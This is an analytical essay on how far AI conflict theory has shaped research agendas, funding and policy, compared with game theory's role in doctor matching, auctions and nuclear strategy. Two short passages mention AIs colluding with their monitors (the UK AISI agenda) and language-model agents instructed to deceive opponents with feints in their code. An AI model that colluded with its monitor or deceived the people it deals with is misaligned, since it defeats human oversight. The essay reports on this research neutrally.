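Two of Hammond and colleagues' recommendations address the danger. The first is to keep humans involved in high-stakes decisions and restrict which commitments AI agents may make. The second is to design agents that can renegotiate commitments fairly when circumstances change. This resembles the renegotiation programs that DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé described in 2024, but Hammond and colleagues support it with other work on negotiation, some of it more than twenty years old, and it does not depend on the theorem about renegotiation.

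They also write that, in theory, being able to read each other's code helps agents trust one another and reach better outcomes, citing Tennenholtz and Oesterheld among others. But they concede that mutual transparency "has yet to find practical applications". They cite the 2022 paper by Critch, Dennis and Russell for this, so the judgment comes from people who work on the theory. Hammond and colleagues similarly write that researchers have proved that simulating another agent before dealing with it can reduce losses from mistrust, but that nobody had studied this with strategic agents in the real world.

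The same section thus uses a concept from a forum post to describe a risk and presents the theorems on programs that read code as promising work that nobody has used. This is about as close as the published record comes to showing the charge and the defense together. Because theorists helped to produce the report, its use of the concept is weaker evidence for the defense than it looks. The lack of any reported application of the theorems is stronger evidence for the charge, since the theorists had every reason to mention one if they knew of it.

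The opposite happens with safe Pareto improvements, where Hammond and colleagues use the result but not the term. In a passage on giving agents cooperative dispositions, they cite Oesterheld and Conitzer for the claim that instructing agents to pursue objectives other than their true ones can sometimes guarantee an improvement for everyone. They also cite that paper for the principle that agents should play games with the same structure in the same way. A reader learns that such a theorem exists, but not its name or the worry that parties might demand more because the theorem protects them.

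Hammond and colleagues give more space to extortion, warning that AI agents could threaten to reveal private information or could hack another agent to limit its resources. They want designs that stop AI systems from using such tactics or giving in to them. But they offer no baseline for telling a threat from an ordinary offer, and a designer would need one to follow this advice. They note that commitments can also defend against threats, as when a state refuses to negotiate with terrorists, but that it isn't always obvious which of these commitments are desirable.

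One caveat in the report does reflect recent thinking among the theorists. Hammond and colleagues note that it is contentious to assume one can always identify the right equilibrium, or even to say that agents select among equilibria. DiGiovanni makes a similar complaint in the 2026 post on "equilibrium".

### What the Alignment Project takes from the theory

UK AISI says it is excited about using "framings and tools from theoretical economics". Its agenda has four problem areas: information design (how a strategic agent chooses what to reveal), mechanism design, bounded rationality, and "Open-Source Game Theory, Collusion and Commitment".

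The last of these draws directly on AI conflict theory. The institute suggests that AIs may be better than humans at committing themselves, because an AI could share some of its code or its written reasoning. It lists four example research problems. One is the set of open problems that Critch, Dennis and Russell published in 2022. Another is which definition of equilibrium suits interactions between AIs, with Tennenholtz's 2004 paper as an example. The other two are how to prevent AIs from colluding with a system that monitors them, and what it means for two AI models to be independent. For background, the institute recommends the paper by Critch and colleagues and a 2023 paper by Oesterheld and coauthors, and it lists a 2025 paper by Sauerberg and Oesterheld as previous research.

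The question about equilibrium is an example of a result becoming a research problem. Economists often use subgame perfect equilibrium, which excludes any plan that a player would not want to carry out when the time came. In an Ultimatum Game over $10, the responder might threaten to reject anything below $5. But a responder who cares only about money would accept an offer of $4, so subgame perfection rules the threat out. If the responder's visible code will reject $4, however, the threat is credible, because the code will run whatever the responder would prefer at that point. The institute therefore warns that subgame perfection may be too narrow for AIs that can credibly signal commitment.

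The institute uses a theorem from mainstream economics in the same way. Gabriel Carroll proved in 2015 that when an employer does not know what actions a worker could take, the best contract pays the worker a fixed share of the output. The proof assumes that the worker cannot severely harm the employer, for example through sabotage. An AI might be able to do so, so the institute asks what the best arrangement would be without that assumption.

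In both cases the institute takes up a specific result because one of its assumptions may fail for AI. This goes beyond borrowing terms, so outsiders have read the technical work closely enough to know where it might fail. They are still some way from applying it, since the output would be more theory. The agenda sets no budget for any of its four areas.

Theorists have usually asked how agents that read each other's code could cooperate. The institute wants to know this partly to prevent such cooperation, because, like Duclaux and colleagues, it worries about collusion between AIs that are supposed to monitor one another. Its agenda doesn't mention the commitment race, safe Pareto improvements, surrogate goals or extortion, all of which concern conflict between AIs with different owners.

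### Language models that read each other's code

For most of its history, the theory of programs that read each other's code had few experimental tests. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), a 2013 tournament let entrants submit arbitrary programs that received their opponents' source code. Analyzing that code proved so fragile that the best-placed programs ignored it. A later tournament instead gave programs a safe way to simulate their opponents.

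Language models have changed this, because they can read code they have never seen. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well models do this. They asked models to predict whether each of 239 human-written strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. To keep models from relying on helpful names, they also removed the comments and replaced the strategies' names. On this version, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. When they replaced nearly every name in the code with meaningless strings, it still scored 84%. Strategies that involved chance were harder to predict.

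A simple calculation suggests that a reader this accurate could support cooperation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner use the same payoffs as Press and Dyson (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects). Suppose your opponent's program reads yours, cooperates only if it predicts that you will, and misjudges you with probability e. On average, you get 3(1 − e) from cooperating and 1 + 4e from defecting, so cooperating is better as long as e is below 2/7, or about 29%. At an error rate of 12%, you would expect 2.64 from cooperating and 1.48 from defecting.

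The calculation is more favorable to cooperation than real conditions would be. A defector has a strong reason to write a program that looks cooperative, whereas people did not write the 239 strategies to fool a language model. If the model still misjudged 12% of cooperators but mistook more than 41% of disguised defectors for cooperators, defecting would have the higher payoff. The figures also come from a prediction task over ten rounds, so they are only a rough guide to a single encounter.

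Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had one model, Kimi-K2, write programs that played against each other in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players on a grid can collect coins of their own color or grab their opponent's. Each experiment ran ten times, and in each run the agents wrote ten successive programs, each of which played ten rounds. Before every rewrite, the agents could study the opponent's previous program and the results so far.

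Some agents were told only to maximize their payoff. Others also had to avoid deception, and a third group was told to deceive where it helped. Only the agents told to deceive wrote feints into their code, and they tried to exploit their opponents most often. The agents told to avoid deception relied heavily on countermeasures and copied their opponents' strategies more than the others did. But the agents told to deceive did not do substantially better than their opponents.

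The experiment uses the concept of program equilibrium but does not test Tennenholtz's theorem. The theorem does not specify which of the possible equilibria players will find, so universal defection would not have contradicted it. The experiment does address an assumption behind any use of the theorem, that agents can read each other's programs well enough to respond sensibly.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* replaces code with strategies written in ordinary prose, which a language model interprets. The paper starts explicitly from program equilibrium and treats prose strategies as the natural end point of programs that read each other. Prose also offers a way around the fragility of the exact-copy program, because two strategies with similar clauses about conditional cooperation can recognize each other even if their wording differs. The same reasoning that leads to defection against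 an opponent whose policy is hidden can lead to conditional cooperation once the policy is readable.

Specific results matter most to researchers who prove further theorems. Duclaux and colleagues chose eight small programs, some derived from earlier papers, and determined the outcome of all 36 pairings, including each program paired with itself. They wrote some of the proofs by hand and left others to an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude models. This work does use earlier theorems, but it stays within the theory.

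### Language models that sign contracts

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studies commitment through enforceable agreements. Two players, Red and Blue, start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. Entering a square uses up a chip of the square's color. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue chips, and each also has two green ones. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, and a player who doesn't scores nothing.

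The shortest route takes six moves, so a player who uses their own chips for every move finishes with ten chips and 70 points. On some boards each player can reach the goal alone, and on others neither can. On the interesting boards, Red can reach the goal without help, but Blue needs at least one red chip.

Suppose Blue needs Red to pay for exactly one square. If Red pays, Red ends with 65 points instead of 70, and Blue ends with 75 instead of 0. A selfish Red will refuse unless Blue offers something in return, and Red can't be sure Blue would keep a promise to repay it later. Under one type of contract in the experiment, a player can pledge up to 20 of its points to the other, payable on reaching the goal. If Blue pledges 20, Red finishes with 85 and Blue with 55, and both do better than they would have alone.

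Wyse and colleagues compared three types of contract. In the first, the players agree on which squares each will pay for, a language model turns the agreement into structured data, and the game carries it out automatically. A player who has promised a chip but no longer has one scores zero. The second type leaves the same promises in ordinary language, and a language model reads the whole negotiation at each turn to decide whether the agreement covers the proposed move. The third is the contract for sharing points. If the players don't agree within eight turns, there is no contract.

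Six language models played against copies of themselves on 80 boards, 40 of them lopsided. The models performed poorly on the lopsided boards when they could only trade. Contracts they negotiated themselves could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading did.

Wyse and colleagues borrow credible commitment from law and economics but don't test a theorem from AI conflict theory. Their main example is the hold-up problem, in which one party has to give something up now and depends on the other to deliver later. They cite the 2025 risk report for the view that an agent acting for somebody should pursue that person's interests.

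The experiment's design also excludes commitment races. A contract takes effect only when both players accept it, and the game enforces it. Neither player can commit to a demand before hearing from the other, so they cannot make incompatible commitments as the players do in Schelling's example of crossed letters. The experiment shows what commitments can do when both sides must agree to them and a trustworthy outsider enforces them. An experiment on commitment races would need to let each model commit unilaterally and choose whether to look at the other's commitment first.

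*CoopEval* (2026) compares several mechanisms for sustaining cooperation among language-model agents in four standard games from economics: the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma, the Trust Game and the Public Goods Game. The paper describes itself as part of cooperative AI and cites Conitzer and Oesterheld's agenda for the aims of the field. Here too, the paper takes its research direction from the theory, but not its games.

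### Money and staff

The largest sum visibly connected to the theory is a joint funding call from 2026, worth up to $10 million. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) presents the call as a move beyond a decade of work on making individual models capable, helpful and safe. Applicants could request up to $300,000, or between $300,000 and $1 million for more ambitious projects, with decisions due in autumn 2026.

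Schmidt Sciences and its partners name the 2025 report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* as one of three recent inspirations, so the theorists' influence can be traced through the report to a funder's budget. Their summary of the report mentions collusion, conflict, destabilizing dynamics, emergent agency and security, but omits commitment and trust, the risk factor in which the report placed the commitment race. Clifton's agenda and Conitzer and Oesterheld's paper appear further down, in a list of thirteen earlier works that starts with a 1986 book by Marvin Minsky.

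The third inspiration, besides a Google DeepMind paper on networks of AI systems, is "Scaling Trust", a program by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA wants infrastructure that lets AI agents make secure contracts with each other without an intermediary. This would be a way to make credible commitments, but people have long written about contracts enforced by software, and the call does not trace the idea to AI conflict theory. At most, the theory is one of several influences on a decision to fund multi-agent safety in general.

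The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), where the theory is based, has few resources. Its *Summer Update 2026* describes a February workshop on how AI companies could make safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) more likely. Participants from outside CLR urged it to clarify the concepts further and to test models for unambiguously bad behavior. CLR incorporated this advice into its April agenda and has since published a short report on whether models are willing to make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs.

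The formal definition of SPIs dates from 2021, but CLR reports no company that has adopted one or agreed to try one. It says its "very limited capacity" on the topic has held back progress. Of the eight fellows who joined its summer program in June, one was working on SPIs and six on the personas of language models. CLR is still recruiting people who could do the work, and started a four-week online course in August to find more.

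### Inherited terms and coined ones

The terms that have spread furthest are the oldest. Commitment comes from Schelling's Cold War work, and the study of extortion also has roots in that period. Hammond and colleagues cite a 1968 work by Daniel Ellsberg, a strategist who used game theory to analyze nuclear threats and blackmail. Program equilibrium comes from computer science, and Hammond and colleagues cite forerunners from 1984 and 1988.

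The terms coined for AI are "surrogate goal" (2017), "commitment race" (2019) and "safe Pareto improvement" (2021). Only one of them appears in the four documents above, and it appears once. Age explains only part of the difference. A concept from 1960 has had much longer to spread, but "Cooperative AI" is roughly as new as "commitment race" and now has a foundation, a literature and several funders.

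Writers who want to warn about AI and conflict can also use other Cold War ideas. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states deter each other from seizing a dominant lead in AI by threatening to sabotage any attempt. They modeled the idea on mutual assured destruction, and it draws more on nuclear deterrence than on theorems about programs.

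The term "commitment race" may matter little if the idea is in circulation, since Hammond and colleagues describe a danger of incompatible commitments that would make sense without the term. The term "safe Pareto improvement" matters more, because an engineer who knows only that changing an agent's objectives can help everybody would miss the conditions that make the change safe, such as leaving the other side's incentives to threaten as they were.

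### Laws, treaties and company rules

No law, treaty or published company policy is known to use the terms "commitment race", "safe Pareto improvement" or "surrogate goal". The closest official texts deal with related problems.

Casper and Mindermann report that language-model agents are not currently trained to handle strategic interactions with competing agents. They want agents to have the cooperative abilities that Dafoe and colleagues described, and they list the same three failures as Hammond and colleagues: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. They also call for reputation, mediation and contracting mechanisms for AI agents, citing *CoopEval*. Techniques from multi-agent learning, in their judgment, have not yet been applied to the most advanced AI systems, and Hammond and colleagues reached a similar judgment about the theorems on readable code a year earlier.

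Proposals for verifying agreements between states come closer to Fearon's problem. Mechanisms built into computer chips could produce trustworthy evidence of who is running which computation, letting parties to an international agreement verify one another's commitments without exposing trade secrets. This addresses the fear that the other side will secretly break a deal, but it would help less with Fearon's main example, in which a state that grows stronger can openly demand new terms. The argument draws on verification research, not AI conflict theory.

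A companion report on AI agents, published with the Singapore document, reviews rules and guidance on multi-agent systems from the United States, Singapore, China and a group of national cybersecurity agencies. These mostly concern failures that spread from one agent to another. Of these documents, a Chinese standards committee's list of threats comes closest to the theorists' subject, because it includes "conflict deadlock" alongside resource overload and errors that pass between agents. But agents working for the same owner can deadlock without threats or opposing interests.

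Company practice is similar. Anthropic's framework for managed agents limits how far one agent can delegate to others, caps how many agents run at once and keeps their working information separate. These limits contain errors. They would also restrict an agent's ability to bind itself through subagents, but there is no sign that anyone chose them for that reason.

A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2023 would require human oversight of decisions about nuclear weapons. Hammond and colleagues cite it as an example of the limits they want on what AI agents may commit to. But fear of an automated launch is much older than the game theory of AI conflict. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee retaliation if its leaders were incapacitated.

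Legislators have also written conditional commitments into law independently of AI research. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, in which US states promise to award their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote. Each state's promise takes effect only if enough other states join.

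## How do theorists and policy researchers describe the use of theory?

Nobody has reported basing a law or a company rule on a theorem from AI conflict theory. Whether this counts much against the theory depends on what game theory is for, and game theorists have long disagreed about that. Some think its models can only give insight, while others have used game theory to design job markets and auctions. Researchers who study how governments make policy have tried to define and count the ways officials use research.

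### Fables, languages and tables

The economist Ariel Rubinstein told Roell, in *The best books on Game Theory*, that game theory is a collection of fables. A good fable can make people think about a situation differently, but it can't tell them what to do tomorrow or how the West should reach an agreement with Iran. Writing the fable in mathematics makes the argument more precise but leaves out most of the details, which can matter a great deal in real life. Rubinstein said he had never seen a game theorist use the theory to give advice more useful than a layperson's.

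He accepts that game theorists sometimes give good advice, but he credits their intelligence rather than the theory. That makes his claim hard to refute, since a skeptic can always attribute a success to the adviser. He also calls his views extreme compared with those of many colleagues.

Rubinstein (2026) rewrites a Chekhov story in *A ninny, an idiot and an economic theorist*. An employer has 17 excuses for docking a governess, Yulia, one ruble each, and raises them one at a time. She can accept each deduction or refuse and lose her job, which would cost her 8.5 rubles and him the equivalent of 100. If eight or fewer excuses remain, accepting them all costs her less than leaving, so she gives in. If nine remain, she would refuse the next one, because accepting it would lead to eight more deductions, for a total of nine rubles. The employer therefore plans to dock eight rubles and stop with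 nine excuses left. With 18 excuses he could not have docked anything, because accepting the first deduction would have left him with 17 excuses and led to eight more deductions.

After working this out, he asks for the first ruble. Yulia refuses and leaves with a suitcase she had already packed. The employer solved his game correctly, but the game did not describe how Yulia would act.

For years, Rubinstein justified economic theory as a way of clarifying the concepts people use to think about social life. He still thinks the classic work on rationality, common knowledge and repeated interaction probably did this, but he sees little such clarification in current theory. He now thinks people should judge models as they judge stories, by qualities such as originality, relevance and beauty.

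Robert Aumann, who shared the 2005 Nobel prize in economics with Schelling, argued in his 1985 essay "What Is Game Theory Trying to Accomplish?" that science aims mainly at understanding. He thought theorists should judge an idea such as Nash equilibrium by the relationships it reveals rather than by whether it is true or false.

In lectures published in 1990, David Kreps credited much of game theory's success in economics to the language it provides. An economist who writes down a game has to specify who moves when, what each player knows at that point and what each stands to gain. Kreps also thought the theory was weak when a game has many equilibria, because it often gives no reason to expect one rather than another. In Chicken, for example, it gives no reason to expect one driver rather than the other to swerve.

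Schelling, who had applied game theory to nuclear strategy, wrote in 2010 that the payoff matrix was probably the theory's great contribution to social scientists. Drawing up a matrix makes an analyst consider every combination of choices. In the game of 40 and 60, for example, one cell shows that two parties can each make a reasonable gamble and both end up with nothing.

Rubinstein admires Aumann's academic work but objects when Aumann backs political opinions with the authority of a great game theorist. He criticizes the step from understanding a situation to telling people what to do in it.

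### Matching doctors to hospitals

In 1995, the National Resident Matching Program, which matches new American doctors to their first hospital jobs, asked Alvin Roth to redesign its procedure. In *The Economist as Engineer*, Roth (2002) compares such work to building a bridge. The simplest physics of a bridge assumes rigid beams and no force except gravity, but an engineer also has to deal with wind, water and soil.

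Hospitals used to compete for students by hiring them earlier and earlier. By the 1940s, students were taking jobs two years before they graduated. In the early 1950s, the profession set up a clearinghouse. Students and hospitals each submit a ranked list, and an algorithm matches them.

In the simple theory, the algorithm starts with each student applying to their first choice. Each hospital provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the others, who then apply to their next choices. Hospitals again keep the best applicants so far, even if that means dropping someone they kept earlier, and the process continues until no rejected student has another hospital to apply to.

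The result is stable, meaning that no student and hospital would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. A student who would prefer another hospital has already applied there, and that hospital turned them down for students it ranked higher. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published this argument in 1962, but the clearinghouse had already adopted an equivalent procedure in 1951, with hospitals making the offers.

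Theorists proved much more about this simple market, but the real one had complications, including couples. By the 1990s, about 1,000 of the more than 20,000 applicants each year applied as part of a couple. A small example shows how couples can make a stable matching impossible. Ann and Ben will take jobs only together, Ann at City Hospital and Ben at University Hospital, and each hospital has one job. Cho would take either job but prefers City. City prefers Ann to Cho, and University prefers Cho to Ben.

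- If Ann and Ben get the jobs, University and Cho would rather have each other.
- If Cho goes to University, City has an empty job, which Cho prefers.
- If Cho goes to City, City would rather have Ann, and University has room for Ben, so the couple displaces Cho.

Roth had shown in 1984 that couples could have this effect. That was enough for theory, but to design a market he needed an algorithm that worked well anyway. He reports that none of the favorable conclusions of the four main theorems held for the real market. The only one that still held was the negative result that no algorithm can always produce a stable matching and also make honesty the best policy for everybody.

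The departures from the theorems were small. Roth ran alternative algorithms on the lists that about 111,000 applicants submitted in 1987 and from 1993 to 1996.

| Theorem for the simple market | What Roth found in the real one |
|---|---|
| **A stable matching always exists** | It might not, but the algorithm found one every time |
| **Every applicant does at least as well when applicants propose as when hospitals do** | The choice affected 91 applicants, of whom 65 did better when applicants proposed and 26 when hospitals did |
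| **The same applicants find jobs in every stable matching** | Two applicants had a job in one stable matching but not in the other |
| **Applicants can't gain by lying about their preferences when applicants propose** | About one in a thousand could possibly have gained |

Roth still took the idea of stability from the theory, and checked that it mattered. In Britain, the two regional clearinghouses that produced stable matchings survived, while users abandoned four of the six that did not. The regions differed in other ways, so Roth and John Kagel also ran an experiment. In each market, six people played firms and six played workers, and they could pay one or two dollars each to match early. After ten rounds, they could instead wait for a central algorithm, either Edinburgh's stable one or Newcastle's unstable one. By the last few of the next 15 rounds, early matching had declined under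 the stable algorithm but not under the unstable one.

The new algorithm also built on a theorem that did not strictly apply. In 1990, Roth and John Vande Vate had shown that a simple market can move from any matching to a stable one by satisfying dissatisfied pairs one at a time, in the right order. Roth used this procedure in the market with couples, where it was not guaranteed to finish, and tested it on past data. The clearinghouse adopted the algorithm for the 1998 match. Roth attributed part of the success to "unanticipated good luck", because the theory had suggested these results without explaining them.

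This is a strong case against Rubinstein's claim about laypeople, but not a perfect one, because administrators had found a stable procedure in 1951 without the theorem. Before 1983, however, they matched one partner in a couple first and then looked for a nearby job for the other. A couple could end up with one good job and one bad one in Boston, even though two New York hospitals would gladly have hired them. Extending the definition of stability to couples shows what was wrong with this method and why couples were making their own arrangements.

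Roth found a looser connection between theory and design in the American auctions of radio frequencies, which began in 1994. Suppose a company values each of two licenses at $100 million if it wins both, but at only $50 million if it wins one. If it bids $80 million on each and wins only one, it loses $30 million. Economists therefore proposed keeping the bidding open on every license until nobody wanted to raise a bid on any of them. The government agreed, which reduced the risk of such losses but did not remove it.

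Letting companies bid on packages of licenses would remove the risk of winning only part of a package, but choosing the winning bids then becomes computationally intractable in the worst case. Computational tests found that the average problem was not hard if most bidders wanted only a few packages. As with the hardness result for safe Pareto improvements, the worst case revealed little about the cases people cared about.

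Preston McAfee and John McMillan, two economists who took part in the auction debate, concluded that "the real value of the theory is in developing intuition". They thought simple models that isolated one effect were more useful than complicated ones that tried to capture a lot of reality. Rubinstein told Roell that the press and some game theorists were wrong to celebrate the auctions as a triumph of game theory. In 2026, he cited a later remark by Roth and Robert Wilson that mathematical models play a "less heroic" part in designing markets than in the theoretical literature. Still, the doctors' match shows that a theory can shape a decision even when its theorems do not hold.

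### How policy researchers define use

Policy researchers have studied the use of research more broadly. In the 1970s, Carol Weiss challenged the assumption that research matters only when a finding changes a policy. She described a subtler and more gradual influence, which she called enlightenment. *Use of post-graduate students' research in evidence informed health policies* describes enlightenment as the spread of concepts and theoretical perspectives from research through policymaking, without any single study directly affecting policy.

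Besides instrumental and conceptual use, later scholars settled on a third type, symbolic use, in which people cite research to justify a position they already hold. The redesign of the doctors' match was instrumental use. A hospital director who read about stability and began to wonder why couples were avoiding the match would be using the research conceptually. One who cited Roth only to defend a decision already made would be using it symbolically.

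The political scientist Boswell argues that even the idea of enlightenment assumes that research is valuable because it improves decisions, and so overlooks its symbolic value to politicians. Symbolic use makes influence harder to trace. For example, a funding call that lists older works as precursors might have drawn on their ideas, cited them to give the call authority, or both.

In *Climbing the Ladder*, Landry counts a study as instrumentally used only if it led someone to make a decision they would not have made otherwise. Roth's algorithm probably meets this test, since the clearinghouse hired him to write it. The test is much harder to apply to conceptual use, because it is hard to know what someone would have thought without a particular idea.

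### What surveys can show

In 2004, Amara, Ouimet and Landry published the first study to measure the different types of use in a large sample of policymakers. According to *Determinants of using children's mental health research in policymaking*, they surveyed 833 policymakers in Canadian provincial agencies in 1998 about their use of university research, with a response rate of 35.0%. All three types of use were fairly common, and the same conditions favored each, including agency resources devoted to using research and contact with researchers.

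In a later Australian study, Zardo and Collie surveyed 372 public health policy staff in Victoria in 2012, with a response rate of 31.7%. Over the previous year, 50.3% had used academic research conceptually, 44.8% instrumentally, and 19.3% tactically, a category close to symbolic use.

Such surveys show that officials recognize conceptual use in their own work, but they can't show that the research improved anyone's thinking. About two thirds of the people approached did not reply, and those who did may have been more interested in research than the rest. The results may also depend on the wording, since Amara and colleagues asked only one question about each type of use.

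The Dutch study *Looking for interaction* asked local health officials several questions about each kind of use. For instrumental use, it asked whether research results had led to new policy actions or ended existing ones. For conceptual use, it asked whether the results had given them a better understanding of health problems or new long-term ideas. An outsider could check whether a policy began or ended, but would have to rely on the official's own account of a better understanding.

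Other studies avoid some of these problems by counting instances of use. The William T. Grant Foundation describes a study of how American federal legislators and their staff used research on childhood obesity from 2000 to 2014. Of 6,684 instances, 68% were conceptual. *Type, frequency and purpose of information used to inform public health policy* found that staff at public health agencies also used research mainly to understand an issue, but used other kinds of information more often to decide on specific actions.

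The public health study found instrumental use more common than symbolic use, whereas early work suggested that symbolic use was far more common and instrumental use rare. The findings may differ partly because researchers measure the three types of use inconsistently.

These figures make it less surprising that AI conflict theory has few direct applications, since much useful research changes how people think without settling a decision. But they come mostly from health policy, where officials often have findings about the problem they face rather than theorems about imagined agents. The figures also don't show that any particular body of research has had conceptual use.

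### Two scores for agent foundations

The closest equivalent in AI safety comes from Andrew Critch, who later worked on open-source game theory with Dennis and Russell. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Critch scored ten areas by how much they might help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. One was agent foundations, which develops basic definitions and theorems about agency and often includes decision theory and game theory.

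Critch scored helpfulness and educational value separately. Helpfulness depends on what services the research is likely to provide, and whether those services would make extinction less likely. It doesn't assume that only people concerned about safety will use the results. Educational value depends on how much more effective a researcher who already cares about extinction would become by learning about the area or contributing to it. These are four of the ten areas:

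| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent foundations** | 3/10 | 8/10 |
| **Multi-agent reinforcement learning** (training several AIs that interact) | 2/10 | 6/10 |
| **Interpretability** (working out what goes on inside AI models) | 8/10 | 6/10 |
| **Accountability** | 8/10 | 3/10 |

Critch gives agent foundations the highest educational value of the ten areas, and its educational score exceeds its helpfulness score by more than any other area's does. He rates it so highly because he thinks it does the best job of questioning faulty assumptions behind the safety effort. He also argues that AI systems will make so many decisions that people need to understand a single decision very well. If AIs perform a risky kind of operation a million times, even 55% confidence that none ends in disaster requires about 99.99994% confidence in each one.

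Critch gave the low score because he worried that people might apply the theorems badly, not because nobody applies them. For instance, advertisers might use a better understanding of human decisions to control public opinion. The two scores therefore only appear to match the charge that the results are weak and the defense that the ideas are valuable. He thought contributions aimed at real ethical problems could be extremely helpful, and recommended applying the insights to areas such as interpretability and accountability.

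His concept of educational value is also narrower than Weiss's conceptual use, because it covers only researchers who already want to prevent extinction. An idea could score 8/10 without reaching a legislator or an engineer at an AI company.

Critch called the scores "entirely subjective" and said he had made them with essentially no deference to other researchers. He also had a stake in the area, having written or co-written two of the papers he recommended in it. Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2014 paper on programs that cooperate when they can prove the other will, disputed several of Critch's judgments about other areas. He thought most of the post's unusual positions came from unusual estimates of the size of various risks, and he suspected that the best ways to prepare institutions for AI would mostly not look like AI research. Critch's scores are therefore evidence of what one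 well-informed theorist thought in 2020, before any of the theory could be tested on language models.

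## What happened when game theory reached nuclear strategy?

American nuclear strategy in the 1950s and 1960s is the best-documented precedent for the claim that game theory can matter through its concepts. Schelling used little mathematics and senior officials listened to him, while other game theorists proved difficult theorems about disarmament under a government contract. When Schelling won the Nobel prize, Tom Wright wrote in the Irish Times article *Schelling Helped Stop the Cold War Turning Very Hot* that Schelling had perhaps done more than any other intellectual to find reliable ways of calming the Cold War. Historians who have studied the records find his influence much harder to determine.

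### Protecting the weapons

In the 1950s, many American bombers sat at bases that a Soviet surprise attack might have destroyed. Schelling saw that vulnerable Soviet weapons were dangerous to Americans too. If Soviet leaders feared that an American attack would disarm them, they had a reason to strike first in a crisis. Knowing this, the Americans would have more reason to strike first themselves. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. If neither side can destroy the other's weapons, neither gains by striking first, and strategists call the situation stable. By this reasoning, missiles that can only hit cities are safer for both sides than missiles that can hit other missiles, and defending cities can make war more likely.

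The RAND Corporation worked mainly for the Air Force, and its analyst Albert Wohlstetter had been warning about vulnerable bombers for years before Schelling joined the staff in 1958. Schelling later said one of Wohlstetter's papers had profoundly influenced him. Historians still disagree about who thought of stability first.

The decision that most closely matches the idea of strategic stability is the 1972 treaty limiting defenses against ballistic missiles, which left American and Soviet cities exposed. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, writes that the idea arguably supplied the treaty's intellectual basis. But he reports that Richard Nixon, who signed it, wanted nuclear superiority and did not accept the argument for stability. Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger told a meeting that political conditions, not the arms race as such, had caused every crisis. The Soviets,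 who were building a defensive system of their own, found it bizarre that defenses could be destabilizing. The idea may have shaped the options officials gave Nixon, but he did not have to believe it to sign. Both countries then spent heavily on better weapons, including more accurate American missiles, which by Schelling's reasoning made a first strike more tempting.

Earlier decisions are no easier to attribute. Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, looked for signs of Schelling's influence on the strategic debates of the 1950s and found few. One debate was about "counterforce", the policy of aiming at the enemy's weapons and sparing its cities. The head of the Air Force criticized such restraint in 1958 but supported the policy two years later. Field doubts that anything written at RAND changed his mind. The Navy was about to deploy missiles on submarines.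 The submarines were nearly impossible to find, but their missiles were only accurate enough to hit cities. Counterforce gave the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles a job that the Navy's missiles could not do.

In 1962, President Kennedy and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, limited the United States to 1,054 land-based long-range missiles, although the Air Force's bomber command had pressed for 10,000. They decided that the United States needed only enough weapons to absorb a Soviet attack and still destroy a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. This fits the idea of stability, but McNamara had another reason to abandon counterforce, the strategy of targeting Soviet weapons. Under that strategy, every new Soviet missile was a new target and therefore a reason to build more American weapons.

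### Arms control instead of disarmament

Arms control, as Schelling used the term, aims to make war less likely, which might mean keeping weapons or even adding some, whereas disarmament aims to reduce their number. He opposed abolishing nuclear weapons because countries would still know how to build them and would know that their rivals did too, so in a crisis each would have a strong incentive to rebuild first and strike.

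Schelling and Morton Halperin based *Strategy and Arms Control* on discussions at a Harvard–MIT summer study. Within weeks of Kennedy's inauguration in 1961, the book had circulated widely among members of the new administration, many of whom came from universities in Cambridge, Massachusetts, or from RAND.

Jervis (2016), in *Thomas C. Schelling*, recalls that American policy shifted from disarmament to arms control in the following years "in response to the ideas of Tom and his colleagues". Jervis was a leading scholar of nuclear strategy and well placed to know, but he was writing a tribute to Schelling, who had funded two years of his research, and he doesn't name a particular decision or an official who changed his mind. He says that the ideas spread through close contacts with policymakers as well as publications, and that much of the first draft of Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*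 was a top-secret government report.

### A memo for the president's weekend

The most direct contact on record came in July 1961, when the Soviet Union was threatening the Western presence in Berlin, a city Western armies could not defend with conventional weapons. Schelling wrote a paper arguing that if the United States used nuclear weapons there, it should use a few to show resolve and raise the shared risk of general war, and that destroying targets would be incidental. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser and a former colleague of Schelling's, put the paper in the president's weekend reading and noted that it had made a "deep impression".

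Jervis says that American policy had been pessimistic and belligerent and soon changed, but that nobody can know whether the paper caused the change. Kennedy never tried the plan, which may have been fortunate. Paul Nitze, a senior defense official, asked what would happen after the first few explosions. If the Americans used 3 weapons, the Soviets might use 6 and the Americans 12, until one side decided that it would gain more from a full first strike.

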